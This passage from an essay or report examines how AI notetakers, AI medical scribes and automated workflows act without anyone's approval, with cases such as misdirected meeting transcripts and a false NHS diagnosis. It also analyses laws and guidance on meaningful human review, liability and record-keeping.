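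After a Zoom call with investors in September 2024, Otter emailed Alex Bilzerian, a machine-learning engineer, a transcript that continued past the end of his part in the meeting. UC Today reports that it included several more hours of conversation. According to Michigan Public, that conversation contained confidential details of the investors' business, and the deal fell through because of them.

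The mistake arguably helped both recipients. Waninger may have learned why she really lost her job, and Bilzerian learned something about the people who wanted to invest with him. If Waninger's allegations are true, it is hard to feel sorry for the managers. But the same setting that sends a discriminatory remark to everyone on the invitation would also send them a colleague's explanation that he has to leave early for chemotherapy.

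### A record that its reviewer had rejected

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, although he didn't have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse asked about the diagnosis and they looked at his record together. Nolan (2025) reported the case in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* for *Fortune*, which reviewed the records.

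Around the time the man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, an AI-generated summary appeared in his record at his general practice. It came from Annie, an Anima Health tool that summarises incoming documents and suggests codes for them, so the error began with a document rather than a recorded conversation. The summary omitted the tonsillitis and recorded chest pain, "likely angina" and type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses he had never taken. The document had supposedly come from "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

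Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, said a staff member had spotted the errors and started to correct them, but was then distracted and saved the original version by accident. Noble said a person has to review every document before anyone files it or acts on it, and called the case a one-off human error.

A person checked the summary well, but nobody accepted the text that entered the record. The only person known to have read that text had rejected it. In a log of the practice's work, this would probably look like an ordinary review followed by a save.

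Another NHS employee told *Fortune* that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both accounts can be true. Suppose staff save the wrong version once in every 1,000 documents. If 1 per cent of the drafts are badly wrong, they will save a bad draft once in 100,000 documents. At 10 per cent, this rises to once in 10,000, even though the staff are no more careless. The practice could also make this mistake less likely by having the software discard or lock the original draft as soon as someone starts to correct it.

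A record may also contain text that no reviewer noticed, as may have happened with the consent statements in the Sharp HealthCare suit. In August 2026 the patient watchdog Healthwatch England warned that patients are often the ones who notice a scribe's errors. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes one summary that left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. These are collected complaints, so they don't measure how often errors get past review, but somebody presumably signed or saved each note.

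### Systems that act on a saved record

*Fortune* only presumes that the London man's invitation came from the false summary. If it did, no one had to make a further decision for the letter to go out. A screening system can find a diabetes diagnosis in a record, but it can't detect from the entry that no doctor made the diagnosis. When an AI error spreads through several documents, each copy can trigger a system like this.

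The letter also exposed the error, because the patient knew he wasn't diabetic. The drugs and heart disease listed in the same summary might have stayed in his record for years, since no letter about them arrived.

Patients may not notice when an invitation they should have received is never sent. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS patient screening invitations* (2025) describes a failure of this kind that didn't involve AI. When some patients registered with a new general practice, key data went missing or was entered wrongly, and a validation step stopped their details from passing properly to the screening system. Their other NHS services kept working, so they had no sign that anything was wrong. According to Digital Health's *More than 5,000 vital NHS screenings missed due to IT oversight*, 5,261 people got no invitation. About ten of them may since have died, and it isn't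 clear whether screening could have prevented any of the deaths.

*The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) lists other failures of conventional software. A fault in the national breast screening system affected 122,000 women, and errors in matching codes for QRisk2, a calculator of heart-disease risk, affected 270,000 people. A wrong rule makes the same mistake for everyone it covers, so the results look consistent, whereas a tired clerk entering codes by hand makes different mistakes for different patients, and a colleague may notice that one looks odd.

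An AI scribe makes scattered errors and passes them to systems that apply fixed rules. If the scribe leaves out a diagnosis of diabetes, the patient may never get an invitation to screening, and neither she nor the screening service will know that she should have received one.

### How an approved workflow turns silent

A clinic that sets up its software carefully can still end up with steps that nobody chose, for example when someone changes a default. Fireflies' *How to Control Autojoin and Email Settings for Teammates* explains that an administrator can either leave recording to each employee or have the software record every calendar event with a meeting link. Choosing the second option takes one person a few seconds and affects everyone's meetings. Google's *Calendar & Meet settings for "take notes for me"* says that automatic notes may already be on for certain meetings, depending on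 the administrator's setting. Employees therefore can't assume that their settings will stay the same after they check them.

A vendor can also add a feature under a permission that the user gave for something else. SuperOffice, which sells customer management software, can email a user the full AI summary of the last meeting before the next one. The same switch controls emails with background research on the people she will meet, so she can't get the research without the summary. This is fairly harmless if only she reads the email. But if a vendor puts a new feature behind a switch that is already on, the feature starts running for people who have never heard of it. Vosburg gives an older and simpler example, in which a calendar connection that someone approved during a free trial still works a year after they stopped using the product.

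Reviewers may stop opening drafts while the workflow still depends on their review. Suppose a clinic's software files any draft note that a doctor hasn't signed within 72 hours, a rule meant for doctors who fall ill. In January, one doctor opens and signs 392 of his 400 drafts, and the rule files the other 8. By June he has learned that unsigned notes get filed anyway, so he opens and signs 320 and the rule files 80. The clinic's report shows every note filed on time in both months. Managers would see the change only if they counted the notes filed because the time ran out.

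A law firm's article on Mondaq warns that a busy doctor who knows the software has recorded the visit may put off finishing the note, and the transcript may become the "truth copy" by default. This is a lawyer's prediction rather than a finding, but it is plausible because colleagues who need to know what happened will use whatever text exists.

Finally, one tool's output can feed another. Fireflies can automatically pass notes and action items to customer databases, the messaging service Slack, and task managers such as Asana. At the furniture company, the sales manager approves a notetaker for the minutes. A month later the office administrator connects it to the task list to save typing. The task list already emails customers when a task about them changes, which a third person approved. When somebody suggests a discount for the hotel in a meeting, the notetaker lists it as a task and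 the task list emails the hotel. Each person approved one part of this process, but nobody approved telling the hotel what people say in meetings.

### When it is right not to ask

Confirming a request takes time and often isn't necessary. In its letter, Amazon gives the example of a cook who asks Alexa for a 30-minute timer and gets one for 13 minutes. He hears the wrong number in Alexa's reply and repeats the command. If Alexa confirmed every request and each confirmation took two seconds, a billion requests would take up about 63 years of people's time. Amazon says it confirms only important actions, such as sending a message. That is a sensible policy, even though the confirmation failed in Portland.

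There is also a decent case for automatic joining. A deaf employee who relies on transcripts shouldn't have to request one before every meeting, and someone who forgets to press "record" can't record the meeting afterward. A standing rule serves both of them better than being asked each time.

These arguments hold under four conditions:

1. Someone with the authority to do so chose the rule and could foresee what it would do.
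2. A wrong result does little harm, including to people who had no part in choosing the rule.
3. Somebody will notice a wrong result while it is still easy to put right.
4. Nobody else relies on the result before then.

The kitchen timer and a draft agenda in the manager's own folder meet all four conditions. A transcript sent to everyone on an invitation fails the second condition whenever people have said something private, and it usually fails the third, because the first person to notice is a recipient. The deaf employee's transcripts can meet all four if the people in the meeting know they are being recorded and the transcripts go only to her.

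The conditions roughly hold for screening invitations that are sent, since nobody wants a doctor to approve millions of letters, and a wrong invitation causes a healthy person an evening of worry and perhaps a wasted trip. But when an invitation isn't sent, the patient can't notice that it's missing. Requiring a doctor's approval wouldn't solve this, because there would be no letter to show him. The screening service could instead compare the number of people who should be in its system with the number who are, and investigate the difference.

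### Notice, delay and undo

People should be notified while they can still stop or change the action. A notetaker's name in the participant list notifies anyone who reads the list, but the list may be long, and by the end of the meeting people have stopped looking at it. In the Waninger case, the managers may well have known at the start that Fireflies was on. They needed a reminder when she left, such as "Still recording. Lindsay will receive this transcript." The software could also end the recording when an outside participant leaves, or give each person only the part of the transcript from when they were present. Either change would probably have prevented both her email and Bilzerian's, but someone with a bad connection would get a transcript with gaps.

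Some products don't notify participants by default. Fireflies can tell people ahead of time that it will record a meeting, but only if the user turns this on. Google Meet labels the Fireflies notetaker a "potential risk" in its waiting room, which at least prompts the host to look at it.

The Ontario commissioner recommended that the hospital enforce a waiting room for every virtual meeting about patients, with the host admitting each participant by hand, so that someone decides whether each one joins. But a host with many people waiting may admit them all at once, so it would help if the software listed notetakers separately and excluded them from any "admit all" button.

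Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) advises companies to disable automatic sharing. This is good advice for transcripts, but it can leave people unaware that a recording exists. The Ontario hospital discovered the recording only because Otter emailed the summary, and the faculty member at Carleton found out the same way. If the former physician had set Otter to send its notes only to him, the hospital might never have known. It is safer to tell everyone that a recording exists and who holds it, without sending them its contents.

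A delay gives someone time to stop a message. If the notetaker held its summary for an hour and showed the host the list of recipients, the host might notice that a former employee was on it. The notice has to reach the right person. In the Ontario case, the account holder had not attended the meeting, so notifying him would have been useless, and the software should have contacted the organiser instead. A late summary rarely hurts anyone, so if nobody answers within the hour, it seems better to keep holding it than to send it automatically.

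Undoing a message that people have received is slow and incomplete. The Ontario hospital told the recipients to delete the email, and 53 of the 65 replied that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 seemed to have left the hospital. The hospital asked the former physician to have Otter delete its copy, but he didn't answer, and the commissioner criticised the hospital for not asking Otter directly. The patients or their representatives got letters on 17 December, almost three months after the meeting. Two of the seven patients had died, and the hospital knew of no estate trustee for one of them, so it put a copy of the letter in that patient's record.

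Linked notes are easier to withdraw than text in an email. Fireflies' recap emails contain a summary and a link to the full notes, and separate privacy settings control who can open the notes. A company that notices a mistake quickly could therefore block access to the full notes before anyone has read them, but the summary would stay in the recipients' inboxes. Sending only the link would leave less information there.

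### A list of what runs unasked

A log that names the rule behind each step helps people trace a mistake, but they usually open it after something has gone wrong. To find silent steps earlier, a company needs a list of every step that its software takes without asking. The furniture company's might look like this:

| Step | Who switched it on | Who is affected | How they find out | How to stop it |
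|---|---|---|---|---|
| A notetaker joins the sales manager's calls | Sales manager, 3 March | Everyone on the call | Its name is in the list of participants | Remove it from the call |
| A recap goes to everyone on the invitation | Nobody (vendor's default) | Everyone on the call and anyone they discuss | The email arrives | Change the setting to "Only me" |
| Action items go to the task list | Office administrator, 7 April | Whoever has the task | The task appears | Disconnect the two tools |
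| The task list emails customers about changes | Not known | The hotel and other customers | The email arrives | Not known |

The company should switch off any step whose entry is "Nobody" or "Not known" until someone has decided that the company wants it. It should go through the list again when it connects a new tool, when a vendor announces new features and when an employee leaves. The commissioner recommended an audit to check that the hospital removes departing staff from calendar invitations as well as from its computer systems.

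The list will miss tools that the company doesn't know about, such as one on a former employee's own device. University of Otago rules require staff to use only approved meeting assistants and to disable automatic joining, but such rules don't bind people who have left or guests from other organisations. A waiting room lets the host keep some of these people's assistants out of the meeting.

The list may also be wrong about tools the company does know. The article on Mondaq recommends detailed test runs. One way to do this is to hold a short meeting about an invented customer with an unusual name, such as Quillfeather, and include an outside guest on the invitation. A week later, someone searches the company's email, task list and customer database for the name and asks the guest whether anything arrived. If the name turns up anywhere that isn't on the list, the company has found a step that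 nobody chose. A clinic can do the same with a test patient if it first makes sure that no real pharmacy will receive her prescription.

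## What the law requires of the person who decides

A doctor who accepts an order after a one-second glance has approved it under the definition used so far, but a court or regulator may require more. Under some laws, it matters whether a person really took part in the decision, while others require only that someone read the text and are vague about how carefully.

### When a score is already the decision

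Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A company can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law allows it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

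Most steps in the invented clinic, such as adding a reminder to the doctor's own list, give nobody a right to a human decision. Deciding whether the patient sees a sleep specialist is different, because European data protection regulators count access to health services among the significant effects in their 2018 guidelines. The regulators also require the human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result, and they warn companies against "fabricating human involvement".

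The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay a loan and sold the scores to banks. A bank refused OQ a loan, and OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA would explain only its general method, arguing that it had merely supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision.

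The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the law firm Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*, the Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that people could otherwise be left without protection. If the score were only preparation, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, and the bank, which did make a decision, could not explain a formula it had never seen.

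A clinic could create a similar gap if an outside company's software scored patients' calls for urgency and receptionists gave same-day appointments only to callers who scored above 70. A receptionist would make every booking, but a caller who scored 40 would already have no chance of being seen that day. After SCHUFA, the clinic would be unwise to rely on the receptionist's booking as proof that a person made the decision. It is less clear whether the ruling extends to a written summary, such as one that a panel reads before deciding how much social care a person gets. A summary isn't a score, but a panel that has nothing else to read will draw strongly on it.

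It is hard to tell when someone draws too strongly on a machine's output. The Court relied on evidence that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Such evidence is useful for loans, where a careful banker might often disagree with a formula, but less useful when the software is accurate. In the earlier example, both doctors accepted nearly every order, but only the careful one exercised much judgment. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what each doctor looked at and what happened when the software was wrong.

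### The UK's test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrites Article 22 for the United Kingdom. Under the new version, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

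The Act relaxes the old rule for ordinary personal data. An organisation may automate significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Decisions that use health data remain subject to restrictions close to the GDPR's, so a clinic gains little from the change.

The words "in the taking of the decision" matter as much as "meaningful". A practice manager who checks a sample of refusals at the end of the month has no part in taking those decisions. A doctor probably has no part either if a referral goes out because he let a veto window expire, and the same seems true if it goes out under a rule he set the previous month. It is less clear whether a doctor who approves a letter after a one-second glance takes part in the decision. He is present and could refuse, but if the letter takes twenty seconds to read, it's hard to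 see what his involvement adds.

A right to human involvement in decisions gives little protection against an omission. If a doctor promises a patient a referral and the AI scribe never drafts it, nobody at the clinic or the vendor has made a decision that the patient can contest.

### Being able to overrule the machine

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any given case, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

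Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A veto window, in which the software acts unless the doctor stops it in time, could satisfy Article 14 because the doctor can override the software. It could still fail Article 22 of the GDPR if the doctor never looks at the output.

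The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is the weakest of these requirements. Even with on-screen warnings and training, a doctor who knows that people over-rely on software may still do so late in the day. In Olson's cockpit experiments, pilots who distrusted the automation detected fewer conflicts. A requirement to test how many planted errors overseers catch would be more useful than a requirement to make them aware of the bias.

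The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The list includes systems that triage patients in emergencies, which might cover a telephone line that decides whether a fainting caller needs a nurse. An ordinary scribe isn't on the list, but it could fall into the second group if it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification. That may depend on whether it only transcribes or also summarises and suggests treatment.

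### Rhode Island's duty to review

Rhode Island has a law specifically about AI scribes. Its single operative sentence, reproduced in Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026), requires providers and facilities that use AI to document a visit to notify the patient and "review the AI-generated documentation for accuracy after the visit."

As introduced, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act* (2026) required only notice. In March the director of the state's health department, Larkin (2026), wrote to the Senate committee that the bill would be stronger if it made the provider responsible for reviewing the documentation. The bill was amended to add that duty, and the governor signed it in June.

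The duty leaves a good deal open. "After the visit" sets no deadline. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) takes it to mean at the conclusion of the visit, but a doctor who reads the note three weeks later has also read it after the visit. The duty doesn't require the review to come before the note takes effect, so a colleague may already have relied on the note by then. It also doesn't require the reviewer to have been in the room. Because it covers documentation, a doctor could meet the duty by correcting the dose in the note while leaving the wrong dose on the order.

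The law's operative sentence does not give patients a right to opt out. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026), the Senate sponsor says that patients will be able to opt out, and the urgent-care journal JUCM repeats this. A doctor may well still agree to switch off the scribe if a patient asks.

### A label that disappears after review

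*California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health to say so at the top of the message and explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed". The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the disclosure requirement as existing law in August 2026.

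In April 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030* (2024) proposed that a reviewed message should state that AI generated it and a human reviewed it. By the end of June, the bill instead fully exempted reviewed messages, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024). The board would enforce the rule against doctors, yet its analysis still describes the old label further down.

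The exemption gives a clinic a reason to have someone read its messages, but a nominal review removes the label just as a careful one does, and takes less effort. In a post on LexBlog, a law firm warns providers not to let review become a "rubber stamp" and mentions a concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

Whether this makes patients less safe depends on how much the label helps them catch errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI-drafted messages contain an error. Assume patients question 20 per cent of the errors in labelled messages and 5 per cent of those in unlabelled ones. These rates are invented, but the one-third catch rate in the table comes from the simulation in which physicians reviewed drafted replies.

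| What the clinic does | Errors the reviewer catches | Label | Errors nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | Yes | 80 |
| Nominal review | 5% | No | 90 |
| Review as in the simulation | 33% | No | 63 |
| The same review, with the label kept | 33% | Yes | 53 |

With these figures, the exemption makes patients safer only if the reviewer catches more than about 16 per cent of the errors. Below that rate, an unreviewed message with a warning would be safer for the patient.

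A clinic might not choose the last row, even though it looks best. If every message needs the label whether or not a doctor has read it, the clinic can save money by dropping the review, and 80 errors get through instead of 63. One can also fairly argue that a doctor who has read a message and agreed with it has made it his own, just as nobody labels a letter that a secretary drafted. And if every message had a label, patients would soon scroll past it.

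So the exemption is defensible where the review is real, but nobody outside the clinic can tell whether it is. If a message has no label, a doctor may have written it, a doctor may have read it, or the clinic may have sent it unlawfully. California could keep the exemption and require the clinic to store a record of who read each message and when. It could also fix a smaller flaw, which is that review lifts the whole requirement, including the instructions for reaching a human. A patient whose message states the wrong dose needs those instructions no matter who reviewed it.

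### Police reports

Some police forces in California use software that drafts an officer's report from body-camera recordings or dictation. The state's Penal Code section 13663 requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy that such reports name the AI program and state prominently that AI wrote them fully or in part. The officer must sign to verify that he reviewed the contents and that the facts are "true and correct", but the disclosure is still required after his review.

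The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage the draft came from. EFF, a digital-rights group that campaigned for the law, expected the first draft to help defence lawyers, judges and supervisors see which parts of the report the software wrote. EFF has also accused the software's makers of designing it to obscure which parts those are.

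If an AI draft says that a suspect "reached for his waistband" and the officer signs it, a jury may take the phrase as the officer's own memory. A defence lawyer who has the first draft can ask whether he remembered the movement or merely accepted the sentence. The law also provides that an AI draft isn't the officer's statement until he signs the final report, so if he deletes a false line, nobody can treat it as his earlier account.

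The required record is still incomplete. "First draft" means the first document that the AI produced alone. If the officer then asks the software to rewrite a paragraph, the agency doesn't have to keep the second version, and the software's new words would look like the officer's when someone compares the first draft with the final report. The minimum audit trail doesn't include edits or times. It must identify the footage, but the section doesn't require the agency to keep the footage as long as the report.

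The officer who signs can verify what he saw and heard. But the microphone on his chest may have picked up a remark behind him that he never noticed, and he can honestly call that part true only after playing the recording.

### What official guidance means by checking

Medical regulators, privacy commissioners and health services have published much advice on AI scribes, and nearly all of it depends on the clinician checking the draft. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents in English, 13 of them directly about AI scribes. In those 13, this check is the central safeguard, but the documents differ on what it consists of.

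| Source | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A hospital trust's leaflet for patients in Devon | Clinicians "always review the notes" |
| Ontario's privacy commissioner | Someone reviews the text before it enters the record, and the software flags unreviewed text and blocks its disclosure |
| Australasian Institute of Digital Health | The clinician confirms that the information is "true, accurate, and complete" |
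| Manitoba's medical regulator | The doctor must "verify and validate" AI content before it enters the record |

The leaflet contains a promise to patients. Only the Ontario rule includes a requirement that a designer could build into software. The Australasian standard is the most demanding of the four, because a clinician can't confirm that a note is complete without knowing everything said during the visit, and few will replay the recording to check.

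Atiku found that the documents seldom state how long a careful review should take or what evidence of it should remain. They don't specify whether the clinician should check the note against memory, the transcript, the audio or the patient's account. One testing report from the south-west of England found errors in the summaries of every product it tested. It also found that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software, so a doctor who has learned which errors one version tends to make may look for the wrong ones in the next.

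Atiku calls the whole arrangement the "drafting fiction". Everyone treats the machine's text as provisional until a clinician accepts it, much as lawyers treat a company as a person. The convention is useful, and Atiku doesn't accuse anybody of deception. But if the review is hurried, calling the text a draft mainly makes the clinician responsible for it.

The analysis has limits. Atiku alone decided which passages addressed which topic, and a second look at the sources removed 344 of the original 714 classifications. The search also left out membership bodies such as the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, because they have no regulatory authority. Their absence doesn't weaken the finding about regulators, but they may give doctors more practical advice on how to check a note than the official documents do.

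### Who answers for a mistake

The traditional view is that a doctor who signs a note or an order that turns out to be wrong is responsible because he decided. He had the authority to refuse, and he was in the room, so he knew things that the vendor and the clinic's managers did not. Making one person responsible also gives that person a reason to be careful. According to Atiku, New Zealand's medical council takes this view and tells doctors that they can't transfer their registration to an AI system.

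The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the best-known reply in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects its reputation and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where blame fell heavily on the operators. A light on their panel had led them to think a valve was closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

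A doctor who reads "Referral sent" is in much the same position as those operators, because he didn't choose the scribe, design its screen or decide to see twenty patients that day. In *Are AI scribes safe?* (Shryock, 2025), the nursing researcher Maxim Topaz says that liability currently falls mostly on clinicians and health care organisations, while vendors' contracts limit their own share. If he is right, vendors have the weakest financial reason to fix recurring errors, even though they are best able to do so.

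Elish's argument doesn't excuse every signer. When the screen shows 5 mg beside a quotation of the doctor saying 10, and he had time to read it, the mistake is his. It seems fairer to ask who could have prevented the error at a reasonable cost:

- If accepting a referral silently cancelled the patient's blood-pressure check, no amount of reading would have helped, and the fault lies with whoever designed it.
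- If the clinic left the doctor ninety seconds to check three orders and a note, the clinic chose that risk.
- If the vendor knew that its software tends to record planned tests as done and didn't warn anyone, it should bear much of the cost.

A serious objection to dividing responsibility like this is that an injured patient could face a doctor, a clinic and a vendor who all blame one another. Holding the doctor alone responsible might not help her either. In many legal systems she must show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor, which could be hard given that most of the physicians in the simulation missed each error. A court can find that a whole profession's habit is careless, but she can't count on it. She would be better off if she could claim from the clinic, and the clinic could then recover a share from the vendor. The clinic can recover that share only if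 its contract with the vendor allows it, so lawmakers who want vendors to be careful should look at those contracts.

Rhode Island divides responsibility differently for mental health care. According to Nixon Peabody, a second law from June 2026 lets licensed professionals use AI for support but not to determine treatment plans. They must keep exercising clinical judgment, but they aren't responsible for "vendor-controlled system designs, algorithms, or outputs". Excluding designs and algorithms is easy to accept, but excluding outputs is puzzling because a draft note is an output. If a therapist signs a note that contains an invented suicide attempt, she might argue that the vendor controlled the sentence. A patient could answer that she became responsible for it when she signed. The exclusion would be clearer if it covered only outputs that the professional had no reasonable chance to check.

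### The record of a decision

All these questions are easier to answer if the clinic has kept the right evidence. A log entry such as "approved by doctor, 18:02" is not enough to answer any of them.

| What to keep | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The AI draft, as it appeared on the screen | Whether the mistake was there before the doctor saw it | Whether the draft matched the conversation |
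| The final text, as the pharmacy or patient received it | What took effect | Who chose the words |
| Every edit, marked as the person's or the software's | Whether a later rewrite changed the dose | Whether he read the lines he left alone |
| The times when he opened it, accepted it and it took effect | Whether acceptance came first, and whether he could have read it | Whether he did read it |
| His identity and role | Whether he had the authority | Whether someone else was using his account |

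Time records can disprove a review more easily than they can prove one. If a doctor accepted a ninety-word order one second after opening it, he can't have read it all in that second. If he accepted it after twenty-four seconds, he may have read it carefully or been interrupted. His own estimate of the time he spent isn't conclusive either. Topaz mentions a large Swedish study in which clinicians reported spending 4.7 minutes on notes, while the measured editing time was 93 seconds. Some of that difference may be time spent reading and thinking, which an edit log doesn't capture.

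The record should also include refusals and the software version. The entry should result from something the person did. If the software adds "reviewed by clinician" to every note by default, the line doesn't show that a clinician reviewed the note. The Sharp HealthCare suit alleges a similar problem with automatic consent statements.

Doctors have reasons to dislike such records. A manager could use the times to rank them by speed. A lawyer could show a jury a rejected draft and ask why the doctor deleted a warning, even if thec doctor deleted it because it was false. Some doctors might respond by editing less. A clinic can reduce these worries by restricting who sees the log and by adopting a rule like California's, under which a draft is nobody's statement until a person signs it.

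Old drafts can also harm patients. A draft with a false diagnosis of sleep apnoea is useful evidence, but if it stays in the medical record, the next AI summary may repeat the diagnosis. The clinic should store the draft separately, where no other software reads it. Police in California must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report, a rule that is simple and hard to evade. For medical notes, the same rule could mean storing statements about a patient that nobody made for decades, so a clinic might reasonably delete its drafts once the time limit for complaints and claims has passed.
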